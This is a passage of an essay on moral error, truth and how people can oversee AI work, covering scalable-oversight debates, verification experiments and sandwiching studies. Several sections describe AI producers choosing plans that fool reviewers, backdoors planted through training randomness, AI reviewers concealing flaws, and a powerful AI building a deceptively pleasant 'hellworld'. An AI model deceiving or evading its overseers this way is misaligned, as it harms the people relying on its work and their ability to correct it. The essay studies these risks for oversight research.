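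Gambling has no standard for a fair outcome separate from the betting itself. If four friends each bring £10 and make fair bets, any division of the £40 at the end is fair. Rawls calls this pure procedural justice, and it requires the friends to actually play. Someone who took the £40 without playing would be stealing, even though fair bets could have given them all of it.

### Final rulings and correct ones

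A court's ruling can be final and still be wrong about the law. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued this in *The Concept of Law* (1961), in reply to the claim that the law is whatever the courts say it is. He compared a court to the scorer in a game. Players can keep the score themselves, but they argue, so they appoint a scorer whose rulings are final. The scoring rule stays the same as before, and the scorer's job is to apply it. At the 1986 World Cup, for example, the referee allowed a goal that Diego Maradona had punched into the net. The goal counted and England lost 2–1, even though the ruling was wrong under the rules at the time.

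Hart imagined another game, "scorer's discretion", in which the only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer says, so the scorer cannot make a mistake. The same is true of the human answers in the theorems about debate, which count as correct by definition. An ordinary game can survive some bad rulings, but Hart thought that if the scorer ignores the rule often enough and the players go along with it, they are no longer playing the original game.

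In *A Paradox of Hart's Fallible Finality*, Kristan objects that Hart's distinction leads to a contradiction. If officials must carry out a final ruling that misapplies the law, it is sometimes legally correct to do what is not legally correct. Kristan tests three ways of solving the problem and concludes that none of them supports keeping the distinction. But the football example suggests that the contradiction is only apparent. The referee was wrong to award the goal, and the officials were right to record the score as 2–1 afterwards, because different rules apply to the two acts.

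As *Hart on Judicial Discretion* explains, Hart accepted that courts make new rules at the margins, where the existing ones run out. He did not think that every case has a right answer for the court to find. He denied only that this makes the whole of the law a matter of scorer's discretion, in which the rule is whatever the scorer decides.

### Whether an unprovable claim can be true

Ronald Dworkin thought the law leaves cases without a right answer much less often than Hart supposed. In *No Right Answer?*, Dworkin (1978) imagines a statute that makes "sacrilegious" contracts invalid. Tom and Tim sign a contract on a Sunday, and their community is divided over whether that alone makes it sacrilegious. Lawyers could know exactly what the legislators wrote and what everyone in the community believes, and still disagree about whether the contract is valid. Dworkin argues that the question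 can still have a right answer, which the judge has to find rather than invent.

Dworkin replies that this conclusion needs an extra premise, which he calls the demonstrability thesis. According to this thesis, a proposition cannot be true if nobody can demonstrate it even when they know all the hard facts. Hard facts are facts about the physical world and about how people behave and think. To demonstrate a proposition is to give an argument that anyone who understands the language would be irrational to reject. The thesis would be reasonable if nothing but hard facts could make a legal claim true.

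His counterexample is a group of readers who discuss David Copperfield, the hero of Dickens's novel, as if he were a real person. They agree to call a claim about David true if it explains what Dickens wrote about him better than its denial does. One of them suggests that David had a love affair with his school friend Steerforth, which Dickens never mentions. Readers who know the book by heart may disagree about this, and none can force the others to give in. One answer may still fit the novel better than the other. If there are facts about fit, some claims about David are true even though nobody can demonstrate them.

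Dworkin thinks lawyers are in a similar position when they ask which answer best fits the rest of the law and its justification. Two answers could be tied, and then neither would be right. He expects ties to be rare in a legal system with a large body of law, just as a long novel settles more questions about its hero than a short one.

Dworkin's example doesn't prove that one answer fits better when trained readers disagree, and a sceptic can still doubt it. But the sceptic now has to argue that there are no facts about fit, because it is no longer enough to point out that nobody can prove the answer.

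### Truth without a test for truth

People make mistakes, alone and in groups, and Karl Popper argues in *On Sources of Knowledge and Ignorance* that the idea of a mistake involves an objective truth they can miss. He also thinks there is no criterion of truth, or test that picks out true statements. Descartes believed he had one, that clear and distinct ideas must be true, but the physics he built on such ideas was wrong.

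According to Popper, people have tests that can reveal falsehood, at least if they are lucky. If a suspect claims to have been in both Leeds and London at noon on the same day, the claim is false. But if the story is perfectly consistent, the suspect may be telling the truth or may have prepared well. Popper quotes the Greek poet Xenophanes, who wrote that a man who happened to utter the final truth would not know it.

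Popper wanted people to ask how they can find and remove errors instead of which sources they can trust. Suppose a newspaper reports that the prime minister is coming home early, and a reader doubts it. She could ask who told the newspaper, then how that person knew, and so on, but she would never finish, because each witness relies on other things they have learned. If she has a friend in the prime minister's office, she can find out much faster by telephoning. Popper's advice to test the claim itself is good when somebody can do so, but Goldman's patient can't test her surgeons' advice, so she asks about their records.

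Popper describes truth as agreement with the facts. That description is easy to apply to claims about the prime minister's travel plans or the aether. It is harder to see what a verdict about cruelty or fairness would have to agree with. This is one reason some philosophers define truth in terms of inquiry.

### Truth as what inquiry would reach

In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce defined truth as the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". In his example, one scientist works out the speed of light from eclipses of Jupiter's moons and another from mirrors in a laboratory. Their results differ at first but converge as the methods improve. For Peirce, the true speed is the one everybody would eventually settle on.

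Peirce allowed that, even on this definition, stubbornness could keep a false opinion in place for as long as the human race lasts. The opinion would still be false, because enough investigation would have overturned it. His definition rules out only an error that no amount of investigation could expose.

The number of people who crossed London Bridge on a given day in 1700 may be a counterexample to Peirce's definition of truth. Peirce considered lost books and forgotten events, and answered that nobody can say what investigation would uncover if it went on long enough. But if every trace of that crowd has gone, no amount of investigation would recover its size, so the definition is probably wrong for facts about the past.

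The British philosopher Crispin Wright developed a more cautious version in *Truth and Objectivity* (1992). He calls a statement superassertible if someone has, or could have, a justification for it that would survive any scrutiny and any further information. For example, a fingerprint may justify a jury in finding that the defendant was in the room. That justification would not survive if a later inquiry would show that the laboratory had mixed up two samples, but the finding is superassertible as long as some justification for it would survive every possible inquiry. Unlike Peirce's definition, this doesn't require everyone to agree or inquiry to have an end.

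Wright does not claim that being true always amounts to being superassertible. It may for comedy, since it is hard to believe that a joke could be funny if nobody could ever find it funny, however well they understood it, but it may not for claims about the crowd on London Bridge. Whether a verdict could be wrong without anyone ever being able to discover the error would then depend on its subject, and morality is among the most disputed cases. Someone who thinks moral truth is what reflection would reach still needs to know whether real people's reflection would reach it, which is the doubt about Christiano's threshold for self-correcting deliberation.

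### What it means to think "I might be wrong"

Philosophers have tested the link between truth and inquiry in a long dispute about moral error. Guest (2016), in *Dworkin's 'one-right-answer' thesis*, thinks it is obvious from the logic of moral argument that people can be wrong. This possibility needs more explanation if, as expressivists hold, moral judgements express attitudes such as disapproval and do not describe facts. Bex-Priestley (2018), in *Error and the Limits of Quasi-Realism*, points out that someone who believes the cat is on the mat when it isn't has made a mistake, while someone who wants it there is merely disappointed. If a moral judgement is more like a want than a belief, it is unclear how it could be mistaken.

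The philosopher Simon Blackburn tried to show that expressivists can say the same things about morality as everyone else, a project he called quasi-realism. They can say it is true that torture is wrong, for instance, because that expresses the same disapproval as saying torture is wrong. In *Ruling Passions* (1998) he gave an account of moral doubt. Suppose Ann thinks eating meat is wrong. She admires qualities such as being informed, imaginative and coherent, and knows that other people form bad opinions because they lack them. Blackburn writes that it would be "unpardonably smug" to exempt oneself from the same possibility. When Ann thinks she might be wrong, she is thinking that she might change her mind if she had more of those qualities.

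In *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error*, Egan (2007) objected that Blackburn's account fails for one kind of error. Egan calls a belief stable if no change that the believer would regard as an improvement would lead her to give it up. Ridge (2015), in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken*, clarifies that she may go through a long series of changes, judging each by the standards she holds at the time. Suppose Ann wonders whether one of her stable beliefs is false. On Blackburn's account, she is wondering whether some improvement would overturn a belief that no improvement would overturn, which makes no sense.

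But Ann can easily think this about someone else. Philosophers use the example of an ideally coherent Caligula, whose only aim is to make others suffer as much as possible. His beliefs and desires fit together perfectly, and nothing he would call an improvement would change his mind. Ann thinks he is wrong and always would be. She therefore has a guarantee against a kind of error he is open to, simply because she judges by her own standards. Egan concludes that quasi-realism makes people smug after all.

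Blackburn answered in 2009 that Egan had confused two claims. He accepted that a belief is true if it would survive every improvement, but not that it is true if it would survive every change the believer would recognise as an improvement, since Ann might be too dogmatic to recognise some real improvements. Sebastian Köhler replied in 2015 that this doesn't explain what Ann is thinking when she suspects herself of a stable error. For an expressivist, calling a change an improvement expresses approval of it, so Ann can't pick out real improvements that are different from the ones she approves of.

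### A pen that would fall but could fail to

Ridge tries to rescue Blackburn's project by distinguishing what would happen from what could happen. He is confident that his pen would fall if he dropped it, but he can consistently allow that it could fail to fall, because he isn't absolutely certain that no fairy will hold it up. Similarly, Ann can believe that no improvement would change her mind about eating meat, while admitting that one could. She can therefore regard her belief as stable and still think she might be mistaken.

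Ridge's own example is the belief that pleasure is sometimes good in itself. He can't imagine what evidence would make him abandon it, but that might be a failure of imagination. Some able philosophers argue that nothing is really good, and he thinks it would be arrogant to give their view no chance at all. His reply assumes that an expressivist can make sense of being more or less confident in a moral claim, which he admits is a substantial assumption.

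If Ann were completely certain that no improvement could ever change her mind, she would have to conclude that she couldn't be mistaken. Ridge accepts this, but blames Ann instead of expressivism, because anybody with that much confidence in a moral opinion is already smug.

Gamester (2021), in *Fallibility without Facts*, shows why Ridge's reply does not work. Ridge has explained how Ann can think that her belief is stable and that it could be mistaken, but Egan's challenge was to explain how she can think that it could be both stable and mistaken. It makes sense to say that the pen would fall but could fail to fall, though not that it could both fall and not fall. On Ridge's account, Ann is mistaken only in cases where some improvement changes her mind. Her belief is not stable in those cases, so she still cannot suspect herself of the error she attributes to Caligula.

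Bex-Priestley reaches the same conclusion without assuming that Ann is certain of anything. One of her beliefs might be stable without her knowing it, and an expressivist has to accept that if the belief is stable, it is true. Ridge had dismissed a similar argument, arguing that Ann can use her current standards to criticise a more dogmatic version of herself. That objection works if Ann has become dogmatic, but Bex-Priestley's argument is about the beliefs and standards she already has.

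### Accepting the conclusion

Bex-Priestley accepts that expressivists cannot suspect their own stable beliefs of being false, and thinks they should not mind. Ann can still doubt every moral opinion she holds. She may be wrong about eating meat, and other people may be far better at thinking about such questions. But she can't believe that she is wrong in a way that no improvement would correct.

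An expressivist could say that Caligula would eventually correct his views, because there will always be some change that he would welcome and that leads towards the truth. She could also say that moral truth is relative, so that his views are correct for him. Bex-Priestley finds both replies unattractive and instead claims an advantage over Caligula. Ann can know without evidence that she is capable of correcting herself, but she needs evidence to know it about anyone else. This advantage is smaller than it sounds, because Ann can learn from experience that her neighbours are as capable of correcting themselves as she is, since people usually have much the same abilities.

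He even counts the result in favour of expressivism. Someone who believes in independent moral facts has to explain why Caligula is cut off from them and she isn't. An expressivist cannot coherently think of herself as cut off, so she doesn't have to rule it out. A critic may answer that being unable to think something doesn't make it false. If moral facts do exist independently of anyone's attitudes, people who cannot conceive of missing them could still miss them.

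Lenman (2014), in *Gibbardian Humility*, avoids the problem differently. He imagines the Others, clever beings in a distant galaxy whose moral beliefs are strange and perhaps horrible. He sees no point in declaring that they are wrong and he is right, because people argue about morality with those they have to live with. Gamester replies that the Others might come to Earth, and that people here may disagree just as deeply.

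### When reasonable people would never agree

Gamester thinks Bex-Priestley is half right. If Ann's outlook is better informed and more sensitive than Caligula's, his insensitivity gives her a good reason to think he may be stuck in an error that she can escape. That reason doesn't depend on the better outlook being hers. But if Ben thinks eating meat is acceptable, and his outlook is no worse than Ann's by her own standards, her only reason to claim an advantage over him is that her outlook is her own.

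His solution is to count Ben's possible improvements as well as Ann's. Ann could reach different outlooks through successive changes, each an improvement by the standards she holds at the time. Her improvements favour the belief that eating meat is wrong if, from every one of those outlooks, she could still settle on that belief for good. Gamester calls a belief determinately correct if both people's improvements favour it, and determinately incorrect if both sets favour its denial. Otherwise, the question has no determinate answer.

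| What Ann's improvements favour | What Ben's improvements favour | Status of "eating meat is wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| Eating meat is wrong | Eating meat is wrong | Determinately correct |
| Eating meat is not wrong | Eating meat is not wrong | Determinately incorrect |
| Eating meat is wrong | Eating meat is not wrong | Indeterminate |
| Eating meat is wrong | Neither, as he could settle on either | Indeterminate |

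Some moral questions seem to have no definite answer. It is fine to tap a stranger on the shoulder to get his attention, and wrong to punch him there. Some degrees of force in between are neither clearly acceptable nor clearly wrong, and more information would not settle the matter.

On this account, Ann has no more of a guarantee than Ben does. She can be wrong today, because improvements to her outlook may favour the opposite of what she now thinks. She can also be wrong about whose outlook is reasonable enough to count. Gamester therefore includes the people she would come to consider reasonable if her outlook improved, whatever she thinks of them now.

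One worry is that too many important questions would have no answer, but Gamester doubts that disagreement is often so deep. Disagreement is that deep only if no series of changes that Ben would welcome could lead him to change his mind. It isn't enough that he never does. And if many reasonable people were in that position, anyone who insisted on a determinate answer would have to say that many of them could never reach it.

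Gamester's account still rules out an error that every reasonable person would keep after every improvement. He thinks Ann can make sense of such an error by supposing that expressivism is false and that moral facts don't depend on anyone's attitudes. If expressivism is true, he sees no reason to allow for such an error, because taking the possibility seriously would undermine ordinary moral thinking. This reason is weak for anyone who isn't already an expressivist, since a possibility can be discouraging and still be real. Nobody has gone through every possible improvement, so all these accounts allow that a present verdict may be wrong, and the difference between them hardly matters for a judge working today.

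### Harms that nobody could describe

The same question arises about whole futures. In *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?*, Armstrong (2019) asks whether a world could be terrible by human values in a way that nobody could ever explain to us. Such a world might look wonderful to anyone who inspected it.

At first it seems that a powerful AI that wanted to build a terrible world could make the terrible parts too complex to explain to a human. There is a limit to what anyone can describe to a person, and a tighter limit to what they can describe without changing that person's values. A commenter on the post remarks that few people could sit through a ten-year lecture and keep the same values. There is no reason to expect every world beyond those limits to be good.

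Armstrong then supposes that people also have a trustworthy AI, one that always increases their understanding. It could at least tell them that the world is terrible in an indescribable way. He thinks it could also tell them roughly which of their values the world violates and how it worked out that they hold that value. If the inhabitants of a happy-looking city were the victims of a deception with a billion coordinated parts, nobody could follow the whole scheme, but anyone could understand that it deceives people and that they would object.

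Armstrong argues that human values come from human beings and are vague and changeable, so there has to be some procedure for establishing what they are, such as finding the ones that stay constant or working out what people would want after more thought. Calling a world terrible by our values would mean nothing without such a procedure, and if there is one, the AI can point to the part of it that the world violates. Armstrong therefore doubts that a world could violate our values if nobody could summarise the violation even roughly.

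The argument is persuasive when the value is familiar, as in the deceived city, but weaker when the value comes from a long process of reflection that nobody can follow. The AI could then name the step at which the value appeared, but people might learn little more than that the AI disapproves. Someone who believes in moral facts independent of human beings could also say that a world might be terrible by those facts without violating any human value. Armstrong's argument doesn't address that, because he defines a hellworld by our values.

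People may be able to describe a harm without being able to detect it. A commenter on the post imagined a pain far worse than any known, felt only by animals and by people who can't speak or won't remember it. Daily life would look just as it does now. The reply was that the commenter had just described it. That is true, but understanding the description wouldn't tell anyone whether their own world was like that. The commenter also suggested that some harms might be like mathematical truths that have no proof. The reply was that this is exactly the fear, and that the post was an attempt to find out whether it makes sense.

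Armstrong infers that people could avoid terrible worlds if they had a trustworthy AI that accepted correction and would debate with them or argue the other side. He is very sceptical about getting one, and thinks anyone who did would probably have already solved the problem of making AI safe. His inference therefore gives little support to debate between models that people do not yet trust, because it relies entirely on the AI to find the harm and report it honestly.

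A similar argument applies to good futures. If a future is good by humanity's present values, there should be reasons for this that make sense to us, perhaps only after much thought or with tools whose reasoning we can follow. Some people worry that judging by these values may lead us to reject a future that is wonderful in ways no human could understand. But if a future still looks bad after all that thought and help, it is more likely that something has gone wrong.

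One can also argue that an indescribable harm could not be very great, because a preference that can never affect someone's choices must be weak. This does not hold for harms that people merely fail to discover. A woman whose husband deceives her perfectly for forty years never makes a choice because of the deception, yet she may care about honesty more than almost anything and would leave him if she knew. The argument is stronger if she would be indifferent even after a complete and honest explanation, because it is then doubtful that she has the preference at all.

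A judge can be held to a standard without any guarantee of being right. When a jury convicts an innocent man, new evidence is a reason to reopen the case, because the jury was trying to find out whether he did it. New evidence is likewise a reason to revisit a decision by a person or a model that wrongly approved an AI's work. But the same standard would apply to a jury that decided by tossing a coin, so people would need evidence of how well a jury performs before they could trust its verdicts.

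## Whether a good answer is easier to recognise than to produce

Most plans for overseeing AI assume that people can judge work they could not have done themselves. If they usually can, they can leave the work to AI and spend their time judging it. Leike and Christiano think this is true of many kinds of work. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks people often can't judge even the things they buy, and expects the same problem when they delegate safety research to AI. Christiano and Wentworth often use "verification" for any kind of checking, including much that is really judgement, while Leike uses "evaluation".

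### Leike's examples

Leike argues in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that a good answer is easier to recognise than to produce. He points out that sports fans can tell who is playing well without being able to play, and that shoppers can compare smartphones they could never build. He adds that employers assess their staff in far less time than the staff spend working, and that if they couldn't, promotions and firings would be more or less random.

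He also gives figures from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Writing a paper for it takes at least 1,000 hours, while four reviews together take about 12. When the conference had two committees assess the same papers, they agreed on 77% of decisions. If each committee accepts a quarter of the papers, they would agree on 62.5% by choosing at random. At 77% agreement, the second committee would still reject 46% of the papers the first accepted, compared with 75% if it chose at random. Twelve hours of reviewing therefore produce a real but weak signal, and the two committees may share mistakes.

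Leike acknowledges that a good answer is not always easier to recognise than to produce. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a scribble is somebody's signature. Checking whether a nutritional supplement contains what its label promises takes expensive laboratory equipment, so buyers can't tell, and low-quality products often flood the market.

Leike makes a separate argument about alignment research, and doesn't claim that these examples prove anything about it. If such research were as hard to evaluate as to produce, someone who solved the alignment problem couldn't convince anybody else, and every AI developer would have to find the solution again. Leike finds this implausible. But he also writes that alignment researchers largely disagree about whether any given piece of conceptual work is real progress, so part of the field may already be in that position.

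AI help could make evaluation easier. Leike explained in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that a programmer who is told which line of code fails, and on which input, can confirm the bug much more easily than she could have found it. He hopes to use AI for all alignment research whose flaws people could confirm once somebody pointed them out. He thinks one of the core difficulties is knowing which research is of that kind.

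### Programs that halt

Wentworth's best-known counterexample comes from computer science. Some programs halt and others run for ever. Anyone can write a program that halts, such as one that prints "hello" and stops. But no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it halts.

Suppose somebody had written a checker that could correctly predict whether any program will eventually halt. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on itself and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker predicts that the program will halt, the program runs for ever, and if it predicts that the program will run for ever, the program halts. The checker is wrong either way, so no such checker can exist.

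Writing a program that halts is trivial, but checking whether a program halts is impossible in general. The producer needs only one program and can choose a simple one, while the checker has to handle every program. Christiano replies that a customer is in a better position than the checker because the customer can refuse a program he can't check. Suppose he asks for a program that halts and receives one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic and stops when it finds one. He can't tell whether it will ever halt, so he asks for another. Similarly, someone who asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall, and gets one too close to six inches for him to measure the difference, can ask for a taller pile.

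The producer can also make an answer easier to check by supplying more information. If Alice multiplies two 200-digit prime numbers and gives Bob only the result, he has no practical way to confirm that it is the product of two primes. If she also gives him the primes, a computer can confirm it almost instantly by testing and multiplying them. Nobody knows what Alice could supply to make a research plan as easy to check.

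### Why the class NP does not settle the dispute

Leike's first example is that most computer scientists believe P and NP are different. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that P contains the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time (roughly, quickly), and NP contains the problems whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. Factoring large numbers is in NP, because anyone can check proposed factors by multiplying them.

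If P and NP are different, some problems are easy to check but hard to solve. But NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so a proof that the classes differ wouldn't show how many of the tasks people want to give to AI are easier to check than to do. The halting example has the opposite limitation, because it covers every possible program, including many that nobody would want.

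Whether P equals NP was still an open question in December 2026. In late November, Anthropic and OpenAI had each published a computer-checked proof that VP and VNP, two related classes concerning calculations built only from addition and multiplication, are different. In *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains that such calculations may be much weaker than what ordinary computers can do, so the result does not separate P from NP.

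Many everyday questions don't fit this scheme. A comment on Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) gives the example of choosing a fridge, where no one can write a program that tests which one is best for a particular buyer's long-term values. Another commenter replies that the difficulty arises because nobody has turned the question into a precise problem, and has nothing to do with computing time.

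### Defects that buyers do not notice

Wentworth's main evidence is the objects in his own house. He expects that if he thoroughly researched almost any of them, such as the keyboard, the carpet or the sink, he would find a defect that makes his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. He didn't notice the defect when he bought the object, so the manufacturer had no reason to fix it.

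Wentworth's test case was a portable air conditioner with a single hose, which blows hot air out of the window while warm air leaks into the room to replace it. A second hose would let the machine draw in outdoor air to carry away the heat. It would cost at most $20, on a machine that costs $300 to $500. Wentworth predicted that the second hose would increase the temperature difference between the room and the outdoors by at least 50%, and probably by 100%. Christiano predicted between 33% and 43%.

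Both were wrong. In *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion*, Wentworth reports increases of 10% with the fan on low and 19% on high. But the room was already about 7°C cooler than the outdoors with the machine switched off. On high, the machine cooled the room by a further 1.4°C with one hose and 2.8°C with two. Wentworth concludes that the second hose roughly doubles performance, but warns readers to be suspicious of this analysis because he chose it after seeing the data. A critic replied that the machine had cooled the room to about 19°C on a 30°C day with one hose, which was all a buyer needed.

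This episode supports part of each side's case. Two capable people who had thought about the physics mispredicted the result, and even the measurements left room for argument. Most shoppers would never have run the test, but it took far less work than designing an air conditioner. Christiano distinguishes between recognition being difficult and recognition being as difficult as production, and Wentworth's examples mostly show that it is difficult. Even when judging is easier than producing, it may take more time than an overseer has. If producing a research plan takes 1,000 hours and judging it properly takes 100, an overseer with only an hour to spend on each plan may still approve bad ones.

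### Producers who want approval

Asking for another answer helps when the reviewer can tell that an answer is unclear, but not when the answer looks clear and is wrong. A producer may be looking for answers of the second kind. A comment on Leike's *A minimal viable product for alignment* argues that rewarding alignment plans that look promising to a reviewer also rewards plans that fool the reviewer. The reviewer is then judging work selected partly for mistakes they will miss, which isn't true of ordinary work.

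Leike accepts that deliberately deceptive work may be much harder to evaluate. For instance, someone can plant a hidden weakness in an AI model by controlling only the random numbers used in its training. A reviewer who didn't know this was possible could read all the training code and approve it. Leike thinks some code that is too dangerous to run could be easier to rewrite from scratch than to find a hidden flaw in.

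Christiano's answer is that other AI systems can look for the flaws, so people have to check only the flaws those systems report. He asked for an example of a software vulnerability that is hard to confirm even after someone points it out. In the Underhanded C Contest, programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and Christiano found that laypeople could recognise the winning tricks fairly quickly once someone explained them. Wentworth replied that he wouldn't expect people to notice the hard cases, so not having seen any is weak evidence. Christiano suggested looking for problems that take one, ten or 100 hours to notice, since the question is whether checking is hard compared with producing, not whether some flaw is impossible to notice. In software, people can also prove that a doubted vulnerability is real by using it to attack the system.

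Confirming reported flaws doesn't show that none remain. A company could fix every bug its AI reviewers report and still not know whether they missed or concealed another. For ordinary fraud, Christiano thinks a meaningful chance of being caught is enough to make delegation work. That is reasonable when the risk of getting caught deters the fraudster and the losses are limited, but less reasonable when one undetected flaw could be catastrophic.

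Christiano also thinks the answer varies by field. Good work is far easier to recognise than to produce in mathematics, physics and computer science, but the difference can be small in fields that rest on complicated judgements. He puts alignment research somewhere in between, with large differences among its branches.

### Research that experiments can check

In a talk at Anthropic in April 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith proposed dividing research into three kinds by how hard it is to evaluate. The easiest kind aims to raise a number, such as a test score. Next is ordinary science, in which researchers test predictions with experiments. The hardest is what he calls conceptual research, where people have neither experiments nor formal proofs and can only think about whether an argument is good. Examples include research agendas and accounts of dangers that nobody can yet study. People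 have a poor record of settling such questions by argument, as philosophy and politics show.

Research can move from one category to another. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it made predictions about Mercury that astronomers could check.

Carlsmith would automate experimental research first and then use it to find better ways of evaluating conceptual research. For example, researchers could insert mistakes into philosophical arguments and measure how often reviewers find them with AI help. The plan depends on how much of the important work is experimental. The decision to release a powerful AI system rests on an overall argument that it is safe, and developers can't test that argument by letting the system cause a disaster. But engineers base similar arguments about rockets and nuclear plants on many safer experiments, and Carlsmith hopes alignment researchers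 can do the same.

### What models can recognise, produce and explain

In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI separately measured how well a model can write a good answer, recognise a flawed one, and explain the flaw to a person. A model might write a story summary that contains a mistake, correctly rate the summary as poor, and still fail to point out the mistake when asked. The gap between recognising and explaining matters most for oversight, because a model with a large gap can detect problems that its overseers never hear about.

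Leike, who worked on the study, reported that this gap was surprisingly small, which encouraged him, but he worried that it did not shrink as models grew larger. The models' critiques helped people find about 50% more flaws, even though the task was not hard for them.

Later experiments show that the advantage of recognition depends on the type of task. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, studied factual knowledge by training eight small models on invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to confirm the right cure and reject a wrong one before they could name the cure. When later training covered other subjects, they also kept the ability to recognise the cure for longer than the ability to name it.

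GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern with real facts. They could neither give nor recognise the answer for obscure facts, could recognise but not give it for somewhat better-known facts, and could do both for well-known facts. Recognition was less reliable than production when Davidson and colleagues trained the small models to replace an old answer with a new one. The models gave only the new answer, but often accepted both when asked about each. A model used as a fact-checker could therefore approve a claim that it would not make itself.

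On reasoning tasks, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured how much checking improves the final answers. They tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and calculated the gain as

share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right.

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and a checker accepts 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Then 54% of all answers are right and accepted, and 12% are wrong and accepted, so about 82% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of about 22 percentage points. If the checker also accepted 90% of the wrong answers, only 60% of the accepted answers would be right, the same as without the checker.

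The gains were consistently higher on mathematical and logical problems than on other tasks. Models gained little from checking their own answers on any task, and more from having a model from another family check them. One likely reason self-checking added little is that newer models already check their work as they go, which leaves less for a second check to catch. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the answers from the Qwen3 models and 1–2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

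Long proofs in ordinary language are a harder test. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had three leading models of the time attempt recent olympiad problems. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps in the resulting 200 solutions. The same three models and others then tried to reproduce those marks. Each score below is the average of the share of correct items a model accepted and the share of wrong items it rejected, so a model that accepted everything would score 50%.

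| Model judging | Score on single steps | Score on whole solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56% | 59% |

The weaker judges failed by accepting nearly every step. The two kinds of score that Pandit and colleagues report imply that GPT-4.1 accepted about 98% of the correct steps and caught only about 14% of the wrong ones.

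Claude Sonnet 4 judged solutions much better than it wrote them, but it was not a reliable judge. Only four of its own 72 solutions were entirely correct. When judging whole solutions, it accepted about 98% of the correct ones and 41% of the wrong ones. If it judged its own solutions at those rates, only about one in eight of those it accepted would be correct, compared with one in 18 of all its solutions. Much stronger models have appeared since, and a proof assistant can reliably check proofs written in a formal language.

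Davidson and colleagues describe a third type of task, which they call aesthetic. People can recognise great prose without being able to write it or explain what makes it great, and models can prefer a stronger model's writing to their own. Such preferences are hard to score because there is no objective measure of the right answer.

### A test for a particular kind of work

Leike describes an experiment that could measure how well people recognise flaws in almost any field. Researchers take a real piece of work and have a person or an AI system add a subtle flaw. Each reviewer then sees either the original or the flawed version, chosen at random, and looks for a flaw. Because the researchers know where the flaw is, they can score the reviewers without knowing whether the rest of the work is correct. A member of Leike's audience pointed out that reviewers might notice the alteration without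 understanding what was wrong, so the flaws need to look natural.

To compare recognition with production, researchers would also need to measure how long it takes to produce work of the same standard. Suppose a sound plan for a safety experiment takes 200 hours to write, and reviewers who spend 20 hours on a plan find 90% of the added flaws while rarely rejecting a sound one. Leike would then be right that recognising good work is easier than producing it, at least for that kind of work and that kind of flaw.

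The researchers should then repeat the test with flaws designed to get past the reviewers. If reviewers now needed 300 hours to find 90% of them, writing the plan themselves would be quicker than checking it. The test should also use increasingly capable producers, because today's result may not hold for stronger systems. *Variation in Verification* (2025) describes experiments of this kind on language models, which separately vary the problem's difficulty, the answering model's ability and the checking model's ability. For alignment research, the researchers should look at whether the reviewing time needed rises more slowly than the time saved by delegating the work.

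## What experiments show about judges who are helped by AI arguments

A judge who cannot assess an answer alone can ask an AI model to explain it, criticize it or argue for another one. The model's response may also be wrong, so the judge has to decide how much of it to believe. To test whether such help makes judges more accurate, researchers need questions that the judges cannot answer but somebody else can.

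### Putting the model between novices and experts

In 2021 the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed an experimental design called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers out of the model without help from the experts, who mark the results at the end. For example, people with no medical training might try to get only sound medical advice from a chatbot, without asking a doctor or opening a textbook. Everyone will be in a similar position when models know more than any expert, but in the experiment a doctor can check afterwards whether the advice was sound.

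*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* describes a simplified version, in which an answer key replaced the experts. Participants answered 100 multiple-choice questions while chatting with a language model and another 100 alone. One group answered exam questions on academic and professional subjects, and the other answered questions about short stories of about 5,000 words. The second group had five minutes for each question, too little time to read the story.

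| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, using the best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Vote of four people with the model, weighted by confidence | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People working with the model did better than people or the model alone. They learned to trust its facts but not its arithmetic. Many cleared its memory and asked again to see whether it would repeat its answer. With the stories, they asked the model for a quotation and then searched the text for it.

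Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which strategies worked, an advantage a real overseer would lack. Bowman and colleagues also excluded one of the five people in each group, because those two scored 84% and 89% without help, better than the model. The experiment was meant to test judges who know less than the model, but the exclusions left only eight people. The model also made participants more confident, sometimes too confident. On exam questions where the combined vote had maximum confidence, it was right 81% of the time.

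### Knowing when to defer

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reexamined the transcripts of those conversations. On exam questions, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suspect that much of the success came from a simple strategy of answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answer to the rest.

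Suppose a participant knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions with four choices each. If she guesses the rest, she scores about 55. A model that is right 60% of the time, whatever the question, scores 60. If she answers her 40 questions and copies the model on the other 60, she scores 40 + 36 = 76 without catching any of the model's mistakes. These figures are close to those in the experiment. If the model's accuracy rises to 95%, the same strategy scores 97, so the person adds only two points to the model's score, down from 16.

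The transcripts don't prove that participants did this, because harder questions may lead to longer conversations. The number of messages made no difference on the story questions, where general knowledge was little help and searching the story for a quotation was probably a real check.

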